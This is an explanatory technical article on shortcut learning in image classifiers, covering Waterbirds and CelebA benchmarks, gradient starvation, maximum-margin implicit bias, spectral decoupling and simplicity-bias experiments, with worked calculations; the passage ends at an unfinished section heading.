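# Shortcut and robust features: why training settles on one predictor, and what orthogonality constraints recover

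## Shortcut features, robust features and adaptation with few labels

In shortcut learning, a classifier comes to rely on a property that predicts the label in its training data but not elsewhere. The usual example is a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds in the training photographs appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of trees, so the network can classify most of the photographs correctly from the background alone. It then misclassifies a mallard standing in a wood.

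The background is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the setting where people use the model. The bird's shape and plumage are robust features because they keep predicting the label when the data change. The plentiful labelled data come from the source distribution, and the new setting is the target distribution. Since the source photographs show both the bird and the background, one proposed remedy is to learn several different predictors from them and use a few labelled target examples to set the weight of each. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does this with predictors constrained to be orthogonal.

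Ordinary testing does not catch a shortcut because engineers normally split their data at random into a training part and a test part, which then share the same coincidences. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut feature as one that helps on test data from the training distribution but fails on test data from another. Its toy demonstration used images of stars and moons. In training, every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. A small network classified new images of the same kind easily, but dropped to random guessing once position no longer predicted the shape. The network had learned position, and nothing in the training images could have corrected it, because position and shape agreed in every one. Such complete correlation is the extreme case, and more often a few training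 examples break the pattern.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, point out that the field has no agreed formal definition of "shortcut" and list three in circulation: a feature that fails under distribution shift, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes can break. The first definition is the useful one for adaptation, since labels from the target can test it directly. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reserves the word for a feature that is easier to extract from the input but less predictive than a competing feature. That definition is too narrow here because a feature can be the best predictor in the source data and still be worthless in the target.

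### Embeddings, probes and margins

Much of the work on few-label adaptation starts from a network already trained on a large general collection of images. Each image goes through the network once and comes out as an embedding, a vector of D numbers. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is about 150,000 numbers, becomes an embedding with D = 1,024.

A direction is a vector w in the same space. Its dot product with an embedding z, written w·z, is a number that can serve as a predictor. For example, a positive value could mean waterbird and a negative value landbird. One direction may separate lakes from forests while another separates ducks from sparrows. Two directions are orthogonal when their dot product is zero.

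A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen network's embeddings. Its score is f(z) = w·z + b, where b is a constant offset, and its prediction is the sign of the score. Last-layer retraining is a closely related method that starts with a network already trained on the task and refits only its final linear layer on held-out data.

With the label y written as +1 or −1, the margin of an example is y times the score. It is positive when the classifier is right, and large when the score is also far from zero. The logistic loss turns a margin m into a penalty, log(1 + e^(−m)), using the natural logarithm. Margins of −2, 0 and 2 give penalties of 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13. The penalty shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Training a probe means finding the w and b that make the average penalty small.

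### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two image datasets recur throughout this literature, used much as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) first used them in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. To make Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background, compared with half in the test set.

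CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person has blond hair and the shortcut is gender. Nobody built this correlation in; it comes with the photographs. Each combination of label and shortcut value forms a group, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the group sizes:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
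| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the Waterbirds training images right and exactly half of the test images. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, would be zero. This metric makes it possible to detect failures in small groups, which have little effect on average accuracy.

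The CelebA shortcut is more lopsided. About 2% of the men in the training set are blond, compared with 24% of the women. Predicting "not blond" for every man is therefore almost always correct, but gender can't identify the blond people, since about three in four women are not blond either. A model that relies on this shortcut tends to misclassify blond men.

To measure how much this matters for ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it fitted practically every training image, including those in the smallest groups. On Waterbirds it then reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. This average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it reflects the source distribution. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Their remedy minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. When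 they also stopped training early, it raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. The method requires a group label for every training image.

The CelebA test set has only 180 photographs of blond men, so a single photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, and most published results, including theirs, use the uncorrected version.

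### Two meanings of "robust"

In research on adversarial examples, "robust feature" means something else. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, treat a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to mean zero and variance one. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust, in their sense, if that average stays positive after an adversary has altered every input in the most damaging way that a fixed set of small perturbations allows:

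E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

In the adversarial setting, the underlying distribution of photographs stays the same and an attacker tampers with each one. Under distribution shift there is no attacker, and the plain average of y·f(x) must stay positive over the target distribution instead of the source.

A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Turning a lake into a forest takes large changes to many pixels, so a background can be quite robust to small perturbations and still be a shortcut. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that making a network robust to small perturbations can conflict with keeping it from relying on shortcuts. They took twenty networks that had gone through adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause errors. They fitted a new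 final layer to each on Waterbirds and compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. The gap was wider than in an ordinarily trained network for all ten networks trained against perturbations with a limit on their total size (the ℓ2 norm), and for six of the ten trained against perturbations with a limit on the change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm).

Their explanation comes from a linear model. If the classifier uses only the robust features, an attacker with a fixed total budget can concentrate it on them. If the classifier also uses the shortcut, the attacker has to spread the budget across more features, so adversarial training favors using the shortcut. When the limit applies to each pixel value separately, the attacker can corrupt every feature without drawing on a shared budget, and training favors the shortcut only if it has a larger scale than the robust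 features.

The conflict does not always arise. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analysed a linear classifier on two Gaussian features and found that ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on the shortcut when the shortcut's correlation with the label is only moderate. The evidence comes from theory and synthetic data, so it does not overturn the Waterbirds measurements, but it shows that the direction of the effect depends on the data. From here on, "robust" means robust to a change of distribution.

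### Three kinds of collapse

Collapse onto one predictor means that training settles on a classifier whose score depends on a single feature, even though other features in the data would also have worked.

Neural collapse is a pattern that embeddings can form late in training. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers long after the training error had reached zero, on seven datasets and with three network designs. The embeddings of each class shrank towards their class mean. The means, measured from their common centre, moved towards equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C−1) between any two of the C classes, and the weights of the final layer lined up with them. With two classes the cosine is −1, so the two means sit opposite each other. A network could produce this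 geometry by recognising birds or, if the two were completely correlated, by recognising backgrounds, so we cannot tell from the geometry alone which feature it used. Neural collapse also does not always happen. Hill and colleagues saw little sign of it on Waterbirds or CelebA at the usual length of training.

Dimensional collapse is a problem in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels, typically by learning to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same image. The embeddings can end up in a small subspace, so that 1,000-dimensional vectors vary along far fewer dimensions. This can happen without a classifier. It matters for adaptation only because a direction along which the embeddings do not vary cannot carry any feature, robust or otherwise.

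### The adaptation problem

Chen and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a hospital whose imaging software differs slightly from the software used for the training data, and which cannot afford to label many new scans. In the general problem, there are N labelled source examples and M labelled target examples, with M far smaller than N, and the goal is high accuracy on the rest of the target data. In their experiments, N is in the thousands. M ranges from 4 to 256 images on four two-class datasets, or 2 to 128 per class. Two datasets with more classes use 1, 2 or 5 target images per class.

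Sagawa and colleagues set a different task, in which the model has only source data and is scored by its accuracy on the hardest group. Target labels are useful because different targets can require opposite predictions. Chen and colleagues made three targets from the Waterbirds test images: one where every background matches the bird, one where none does, and one with equal numbers from each group. Predicting the bird from its background is perfectly accurate on the first target, and the opposite rule is perfectly accurate on the second. No fixed classifier that uses the background can do well on both, and even a few labels help to show which kind of target it is.

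A few labels are not enough to train a probe from scratch, though. With D = 1,024, a linear probe has 1,024 weights and an offset to set. Infinitely many choices of weights classify four labelled images correctly, and most of those are useless on a fifth. Even 256 labels are too few to solve this, because a probe can fit any assignment of labels, including a random one, as long as M is no larger than D and the embeddings are linearly independent. The source data therefore have to narrow the choice, but the shortcut predicts the labels well in those data.

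### A two-feature example

Two numbers in place of 1,024 keep the essentials of the problem and allow exact calculation. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the source distribution,

x1 = y + 0.5·e1 (the shortcut feature)

x2 = y + e2 (the robust feature)

where e1 and e2 are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both features therefore have mean y, but x1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 and x2 a standard deviation of 1. Predicting the label from the sign of x1 fails only when the noise goes more than two standard deviations the wrong way, so x1 alone is 97.7% accurate. For x2 one standard deviation is enough to cause an error, and x2 alone is 84.1% accurate. Wang and colleagues measure how separable a feature is by its squared mean divided by its variance. On that measure x1 scores 4 and x2 scores 1.

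In the target distribution, x2 is distributed as before. The shortcut becomes x1 = 0.5·e1, which has mean 0 whatever the label, and its sign matches the label half the time.

The pair (x1, x2) serves as an embedding with D = 2. Projecting it onto the direction (1, 0) gives the shortcut feature, and projecting it onto the orthogonal direction (0, 1) gives the robust feature. Fitting a linear probe means choosing the weights w1 and w2 in the score w1·x1 + w2·x2, plus an offset.

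The example favours the shortcut more than Waterbirds does in one respect, because its source data has no minority group in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. Waterbirds has 240 training images with such a background, whereas x1 always centres on the correct label. Noise still makes the signs of x1 and x2 disagree on about 17% of source examples, so the correlation is not strictly complete, but the sign of x1 matches the label in 89% of those cases. The example's target corresponds to the Waterbirds target with equal numbers from each group, where the background carries no information about the label, rather than the one where every background is misleading.

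## How gradient descent comes to rely on one feature

Gradient descent repeatedly moves a model's weights a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. With the logistic loss, the better the classifier already fits an example, the less that example contributes to the step. Once the classifier fits most of the examples using one feature, little gradient remains for learning any other.

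### How hard each example pulls on the weights

The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) has the derivative −1/(1 + e^m) with respect to the margin m = y(w·z + b). Writing sigmoid(u) for 1/(1 + e^(−u)), this is −sigmoid(−m). The margin changes with w at the rate y·z, so the gradient with respect to w is −sigmoid(−m)·y·z. One step with learning rate η therefore changes the weights by

η × the average over examples of sigmoid(−m)·y·z.

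Each example's gradient is scaled by sigmoid(−m), where m is the example's margin. This factor is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, regardless of which feature produced the margin. If the background alone gives a photograph of a bird a margin of 5, the factor is about 75 times smaller than at the start of training, when the margin was zero. This shrinks the photograph's gradient on every weight, including the weights that respond to the bird.

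On Waterbirds the effect is milder, because 5% of the training photographs have the wrong background. Suppose a classifier uses only the background, so that the margin is c on matching photographs and −c on the others. The loss is lowest at c = log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, where each matching photograph pulls with strength 0.05 and each mismatched one with strength 0.95. The two groups' pulls cancel on the background weight but add up on a weight that responds to the bird. The average pull on that weight is 0.095, compared with 0.5 at the start, so the classifier keeps learning about the bird, but roughly five times more slowly. If the background always matched the bird, the pull would fade towards zero as c grew.

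Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, observed the background's head start directly. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and recorded its average output for landbirds on land, showing it the full image, the bird alone or the background alone. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird. They also derived a condition for the shortcut to dominate early training:

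(strength of the shortcut) × (2α − 1) > (strength of the robust feature),

where α is the share of examples on which shortcut and label agree. The factor 2α − 1 is what remains after the mismatched examples have pulled the other way. On Waterbirds it is 0.9, so the background needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. The derivation assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that its output stays nearly linear in its weights throughout training.

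### The best single direction in the two-feature example

In the two-feature example, both features have mean y, so at zero weights the average pull on each weight is 0.5, and w1 and w2 start to grow at the same rate. To isolate the shortcut's effect, we can hold w2 at zero and fit only w1. The best value is w1 = 8, where the average pull on w2 is about 0.034, a fifteenth of its starting value. This pull is still positive, so w2 grows once it is free to move.

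Bayes' rule gives the weights that training approaches. For a feature with mean y and variance s², the log-odds that the label is +1 given the value x are 2x/s², which is 8·x1 for the shortcut and 2·x2 for the robust feature. The two noise terms are independent, so the log-odds add up to 8·x1 + 2·x2, and no other score has a lower average logistic loss. With enough source data, a linear probe's weights therefore become nearly proportional to (4, 1).

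On source data the score 4·x1 + x2 has mean 5y and standard deviation √5, so the prediction is wrong only when noise shifts the score by more than 2.24 standard deviations in the wrong direction. On target data the term 4·x1 is pure noise, so the mean drops to y while the standard deviation stays at √5, and a shift of more than about 0.45 standard deviations is enough to cause an error.

| Predictor | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
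|---|---|---|
| Shortcut x1 alone | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| Robust feature x2 alone | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Trained probe, 4·x1 + x2 | 98.7% | 67.3% |

The probe still uses the robust feature. The best w2 is 2 with or without the shortcut, because the two features are independent once the label is fixed. The probe does worse on the target because it also adds 8·x1, which is noise there, with a standard deviation of 4 against a signal of size 2. A second predictor orthogonal to (4, 1) would have to put most of its weight on x2.

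### How depth turns a mixture into near-total reliance

Weights of (4, 1) still mix both features, but a deeper model can go further and collapse onto one predictor. This can be seen with two noiseless features, x1 = a·y and x2 = b·y, where a is larger than b. Every example has the same margin, a·w1 + b·w2, and the gradient for w1 is always a/b times the gradient for w2. A linear model that starts from zero therefore keeps its weights in the ratio a:b throughout training. If b is half of a, the weights are in the ratio 2:1, and the stronger feature supplies four fifths of the score because each weight multiplies its own feature.

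A two-layer diagonal linear network computes u1·v1·x1 + u2·v2·x2, with each hidden unit connected to a single input. Its effective weights are w1 = u1·v1 and w2 = u2·v2, so it can represent exactly the same classifiers as the linear model. But the gradient for u1 contains v1 as a factor, and the gradient for v1 contains u1. If u1 and v1 start out equal, w1 grows at the rate 2·g·a·w1, where g = sigmoid(−m). Its growth is proportional to its own size. The same holds for w2, with b in place of a. If both effective weights start at a small value ε, then

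w1 = ε·exp(2aG) and w2 = ε·exp(2bG),

where G is the sum of g over the training time so far. Eliminating G gives

w2 = ε^(1 − b/a) · w1^(b/a).

When w1 reaches 1, w2 is ε^(1 − b/a). For ε = 0.0001 and b/a = 1/2, w2 is 0.01, and the stronger feature supplies 99.5% of the score. With a third layer and the same starting weights, w2 is about 0.0007. Larger starting weights make the gap smaller. With two layers and ε = 0.1, w2 is 0.32 when w1 reaches 1.

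The relation between w1 and w2 no longer contains g, so the gap between them comes from compound growth. The decline in g only keeps the smaller weight, w2, from reaching a useful size later, because g is small by the time w1 has fitted the examples and w2 then grows very little.

These ratios agree with known results about where training ends up if it continues indefinitely. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studied linear models on data that some linear classifier separates perfectly. The weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, the w with the smallest ℓ2 norm (the root of the summed squares) that gives every example a margin of at least 1. At large margins sigmoid(−m) is close to e^(−m), so the examples with the smallest margins eventually supply nearly all of the gradient,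 and the final direction is a combination of those examples. The distance to this limiting direction shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows how the structure of the network changes the norm. In a two-layer diagonal network, each effective weight w is a product uv, and u² + v² is smallest when u and v have the same magnitude, where it equals 2|w|. A small ℓ2 norm for the network's own weights therefore means a small ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) for the effective ones. With L layers the norm becomes ℓ_(2/L), which favours sparse solutions even more. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) proves, under some conditions on the starting weights and on convergence, that diagonal networks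 end at a stationary point of this margin problem.

The optimiser matters too. Adam, the usual choice for large networks, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, cite a proof that in linear logistic regression Adam approaches the solution with the smallest ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the largest weight. For the noise-free features with b = a/2, the limits are:

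| Model and optimiser | Norm | w1 : w2 | Share of the score from the stronger feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, Adam | ℓ∞ | 1 : 1 | 67% |
| Linear model, gradient descent | ℓ2 | 2 : 1 | 80% |
| Two-layer diagonal network, gradient descent | ℓ1 | 1 : 0 | 100% |

The collapse occurs because each diagonal weight grows faster as it gets larger. Depth alone does not cause it, since Gunasekar and colleagues also proved that a fully connected linear network with one output converges to the ℓ2 solution at any depth, as a linear model does. Neither case covers ordinary networks, which are nonlinear. However, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that one small nonlinear network also comes to rely on a linear shortcut when the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

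Training can also stop long before it reaches the ℓ1 limit. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) followed diagonal networks through training. If the starting weights are large, their relative sizes barely change at first, and the network behaves like a linear model with an ℓ2 bias. It then moves towards the ℓ1 bias, but in some cases reaches it only at training losses far below 10^(−100). At realistic losses, the bias was between ℓ2 and ℓ1. The finite formula for w2, which depends heavily on ε, is therefore a better guide to practice than the limit.

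### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases where the most frequent features in a dataset keep a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. They analysed a network with one hidden layer and found that, when each class consisted of a single repeated input, the time needed to reach a given confidence was roughly inversely proportional to both that input's length and its share of the data.

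Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the idea into a theory. They illustrate it with a two-layer network of 500 hidden units trained on two crescent-shaped classes of points in the plane. In one version the crescents interlock, so no straight line separates them, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. In the other version a small shift opens a gap of 0.1 between the classes. Although the data look almost the same, the network now separates the classes by the horizontal coordinate alone, and the boundary passes very close to the training points. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout, batch normalisation and a switch to Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

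The formal result assumes the neural tangent kernel regime and two classes. Pezeshki and colleagues take the gradient of the network's output on each training example with respect to the weights, multiply it by the label and collect these vectors in a matrix. The singular value decomposition of this matrix splits it into orthogonal features. Feature j has a strength s_j, and the decomposition also gives the amount u_ij of it in each example i. The network's response to the feature is z_j, the sum over examples of u_ij times the margin. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the response to feature 2 at the end of training:

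d(z_2)/d(s_1²) < 0.

They prove this inequality for two features with s_1 > s_2, when each example carries mostly one feature and a little of the other, and training includes weight decay. The inequality comes from how much each example contributes to the weights. At the optimum, the weights are a sum of the examples' gradient vectors, each multiplied by its label and by sigmoid(−m). A stronger feature 1 raises the margins of the examples that share it, so those examples count for less in the sum and contribute less to feature 2.

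The proof is an approximation for weak overlap, where each feature belongs mostly to one example. A background shared by thousands of photographs is far from meeting this condition. A shrinking pull also does not necessarily change the final answer. In the two-feature example, the pull on w2 falls fifteenfold, but the best value of w2 remains 2 however strong the shortcut is. Starvation changes the outcome when something, such as weight decay or ending training early, stops the weaker feature from catching up.

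### Spectral decoupling

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs. For two classes the loss on each example becomes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)·m²,

since the squared score equals the squared margin. This loss no longer falls forever as the margin grows. It has a minimum where sigmoid(−m) = λ·m, which for λ = 0.1 is a margin of about 1.6. In the theory, the penalty also removes the link between examples: the factor sigmoid(−m) for one example no longer depends on the others.

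Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling in 2020 on Colored MNIST, where a network must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so the digit's shape can predict at most 75% of them. Its colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour shortcut. When the researchers left only the reversed colours, without the digits, both it and the ordinary network scored 9.4%. The ordinary network was almost certain of its wrong answers, while the other was much less certain, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

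With a modified penalty, (λ/2)(score − γ)², worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Both λ and γ were chosen separately for each class to give the best worst-group result. On Colored MNIST, they acknowledge tuning the settings on the test environment. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) reports a similar experiment on images with one dominant feature. The method gained 8.5 percentage points over weight decay, but only in its modified form and after extensive tuning on the test set. The simple form did not help. These experiments show that the penalty can shift a network away from a shortcut if someone already knows what the target looks like.

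The penalty cannot reduce reliance on a single feature that gives every example the same margin, because that feature alone satisfies the penalty completely. In the noise-free calculation, the penalty changes only g, which does not affect the relation between w1 and w2. The linear model still keeps the ratio a:b, and the diagonal network still puts nearly all its weight on the stronger feature.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, built a dataset of this kind. Each image is a collage of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. In training, every block predicts the label, while in each test collage only one does. With several popular regularisers, and 32 networks in each of five runs, every network used only the handwritten digit and stayed at chance on the other three blocks. *Simplicity Bias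 of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes the same pattern in theory, where the network in effect forgets the other features if the simple ones classify the whole training set.

### Shortcuts that add no information

In the two-feature example, using the shortcut improves the probe's predictions on source data. In many benchmarks, however, the intended feature is enough to predict the label. Apart from labelling errors, the bird determines the label in Waterbirds and the hair determines it in CelebA, so a classifier that reads these features perfectly gains nothing from the background or from gender. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute the use of shortcuts in such cases to the maximum-margin bias.

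Each input in their example has 300 numbers. One is the label itself, a perfect robust feature. Another is a shortcut of size 10 whose sign agrees with the label on 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. The other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. It classified all of them correctly and reached a loss of about 10^(−9), but its test accuracy was below 40%. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and on about 30% of the rest.

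The maximum-margin solution keeps the weights small, which favours the shortcut. Because the shortcut is ten times larger than the robust feature, it needs a weight of only 0.1 to reach a margin of 1, while the robust feature needs a weight of 1. The shortcut gets some training examples wrong, but the model can correct these by memorising their noise, which takes only small weights in high dimensions. Lifting k exceptions from a margin of −1 to +1 using d noise coordinates adds roughly 4k/d to the sum of squared weights. For ten exceptions and 3,000 coordinates, that is about 0.013. The shortcut adds 0.01, for a total of about 0.023, compared with 1 for the robust feature. Random overlap between the examples' noise raises the total somewhat, but with a thousand examples it is still far below 1.

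Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the robust feature if the exceptions are few, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough. The classifier is then at most 50% accurate on new examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label. The result also holds for models with fewer weights than training examples, so it does not require the excess parameters that other researchers blame for shortcut learning.

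A different bias would choose the robust feature here. If every training example must have exactly the same margin, and there are more examples than weights, the only linear solution in this setting uses the robust feature alone. Spectral decoupling pushes margins towards a common value, and Puli and colleagues argue that this is why it works. It succeeds on their linear example even though the example violates an assumption of the starvation theory. They also designed three other losses with the same aim. One damps large margins before applying the logistic loss, one penalises margins above a threshold, and one adds a logarithmic penalty on the size of the score. They compared worst-group accuracy with and without group labels for choosing the settings:

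| Training loss | Waterbirds, group labels | Waterbirds, no group labels | CelebA, group labels | CelebA, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% |
| Damped margins | 78.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 70.8% |
| Margin threshold | 75.9% | 74.5% | 81.1% | 76.7% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 78.2% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 74.2% |

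Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the two runs of ordinary training on CelebA differed widely. But every alternative beat the logistic loss in every column, including those with settings chosen without group labels. The gains are much smaller than the 43 points that Pezeshki and colleagues reported on CelebA. Most of the difference comes from the baseline, which rose from 40.4% to 72.8% once Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate, weight decay and stopping time. Changing the learning rate and weight decay alone changed the baseline by more than 20 points.

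They suggest that large values of both keep training too unstable to build up large margins, much as a margin penalty does. In their best ordinary CelebA run, the loss was about 0.4 both on examples where the shortcut worked and on those where it failed. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) analyses an idealised network with separate parts for the robust feature and the shortcut. In this network, correctly classified examples where the shortcut agrees with the label contribute a vanishing share of the gradient, so most of it comes from misclassified examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label.

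A 2025 analysis by Vasudeva and colleagues gives reason to doubt that saturation is the full explanation. They studied a two-layer network on data where the best boundary uses two coordinates. Under gradient descent, every hidden unit lined up with the first coordinate and the boundary became a straight line. Under a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, some units also responded to the second coordinate, and the boundary bent. Their proof uses a linear loss, which gives every example equal weight in the gradient throughout training, so the collapse under gradient descent cannot come from examples losing their influence.

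In their experiments, Adam also gave better worst-group accuracy than stochastic gradient descent on Waterbirds and CelebA. But the evidence on Adam is mixed, since it did not restore the curved boundary in Pezeshki and colleagues' crescents. Puli and colleagues cite proofs that Adam shares the maximum-margin bias, and they used it for all the runs in the table above, including the ordinary training that did worst.

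## Which feature wins: predictive strength against ease of learning

Training can favor a less predictive feature over a more predictive one, although a common shorthand for shortcut learning is that it picks the most predictive. The shortcut in the two-feature example is the better predictor, but in Puli and colleagues' linear example a large shortcut outweighed a perfect predictor. To find out how general this is, researchers have built datasets in which they can set a feature's predictive strength and its ease of learning separately.

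### Digits joined to photographs

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) counted the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy a feature allows. The fewer pieces it needs, the simpler the feature. The boundary needs one piece if the two classes lie on opposite sides of a point, and four if the classes alternate in five bands, a layout called a 5-slab.

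Their dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 into a single image. Every image shows a zero with a car in one class and a one with a truck in the other. There are 50,000 training images. Either half is enough to tell the classes apart, though the photographs are harder to classify. GoogLeNet, a standard image network, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

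A swap test shows which half of an image a trained network uses. The experimenter replaces one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that this half no longer carries information about the label. If performance drops to chance, the network depended on that half, and if performance stays the same, the network ignored it.

Shah and colleagues ran the test on four image networks: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. They measured how well each network's scores ranked one class above the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Swapping the photographs left this measure at 1.00 for all four networks, while swapping the digits lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.53. Two other combinations of digits and objects gave nearly the same result. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* reports a later experiment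 on similar images, in which about 99% of the network's test predictions matched the digit. The swap test uses only the networks' outputs, so it cannot show whether information about the photograph survives inside them.

Lack of capacity does not explain the result. On synthetic data with one linear feature and 249 slab features, a network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the linear feature. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, networks learned the slabs perfectly from the same number of examples. Switching to Adam or RMSProp, changing the activation function, and adding dropout or weight decay made no difference on the synthetic data.

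Adversarial training on MNIST-CIFAR, with changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel value, raised accuracy under attack from about zero to 98% or 99%. Accuracy in the swap test stayed near 50%, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the networks still used only the digit. Their table lists the swap-test figures as the result of swapping the photographs, which would imply that the networks used only the photograph, so the heading is probably wrong. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.3 leaves a black-and-white digit legible. The digit alone is then enough to withstand the attack, and using the photograph as well would help little in training.

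The experiments on ensembles, which average the predictions of independently trained networks, used only synthetic data. When every feature was a 5-slab, different networks learned to use different slabs, and averaging ten networks raised test accuracy by about 20 percentage points, from roughly 75%. In another dataset, one linear feature could predict 75% of the labels, and several 7-slabs could each predict all of them. Every network relied on the linear feature and made the same mistakes, so the ensemble's accuracy stayed at 75%. Different random starting weights therefore led networks to different features only when those features were equally simple.

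The two halves of MNIST-CIFAR agree on every training image, so results on it cannot refute the claim that training picks the most predictive feature. To test that claim, Shah and colleagues used data with one linear feature that predicts 95% of the labels and 49 7-slab features that each predict 100%. They trained networks of six sizes and, for each size, kept the best of 180 combinations of training settings. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and it fell to chance when they randomised the linear feature. The networks fitted 98.4% to 99.9% of the training examples, so they had memorised many of the exceptions to the linear feature instead of learning the slab features, which predict those exceptions correctly.

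One intervention, starting a network from weights that already used the slabs, helped somewhat. The network kept part of its reliance on the slabs but also came to use the linear feature.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs max(0, w·x). The linear feature equals the label. The slab feature is 0 for every negative example and +1 or −1 at random for positive ones. After a few training steps, the weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times larger than those on the slab feature, where d is the number of inputs. The slab weights grow slowly at first because the feature's positive and negative values cancel on average, so the gradient is almost zero while the weights are still small and random.

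The proof uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), and covers only the period when every margin m is still below 1. During that period every example contributes to the gradient at full weight, so gradient starvation cannot cause the preference.

### Predictivity and availability

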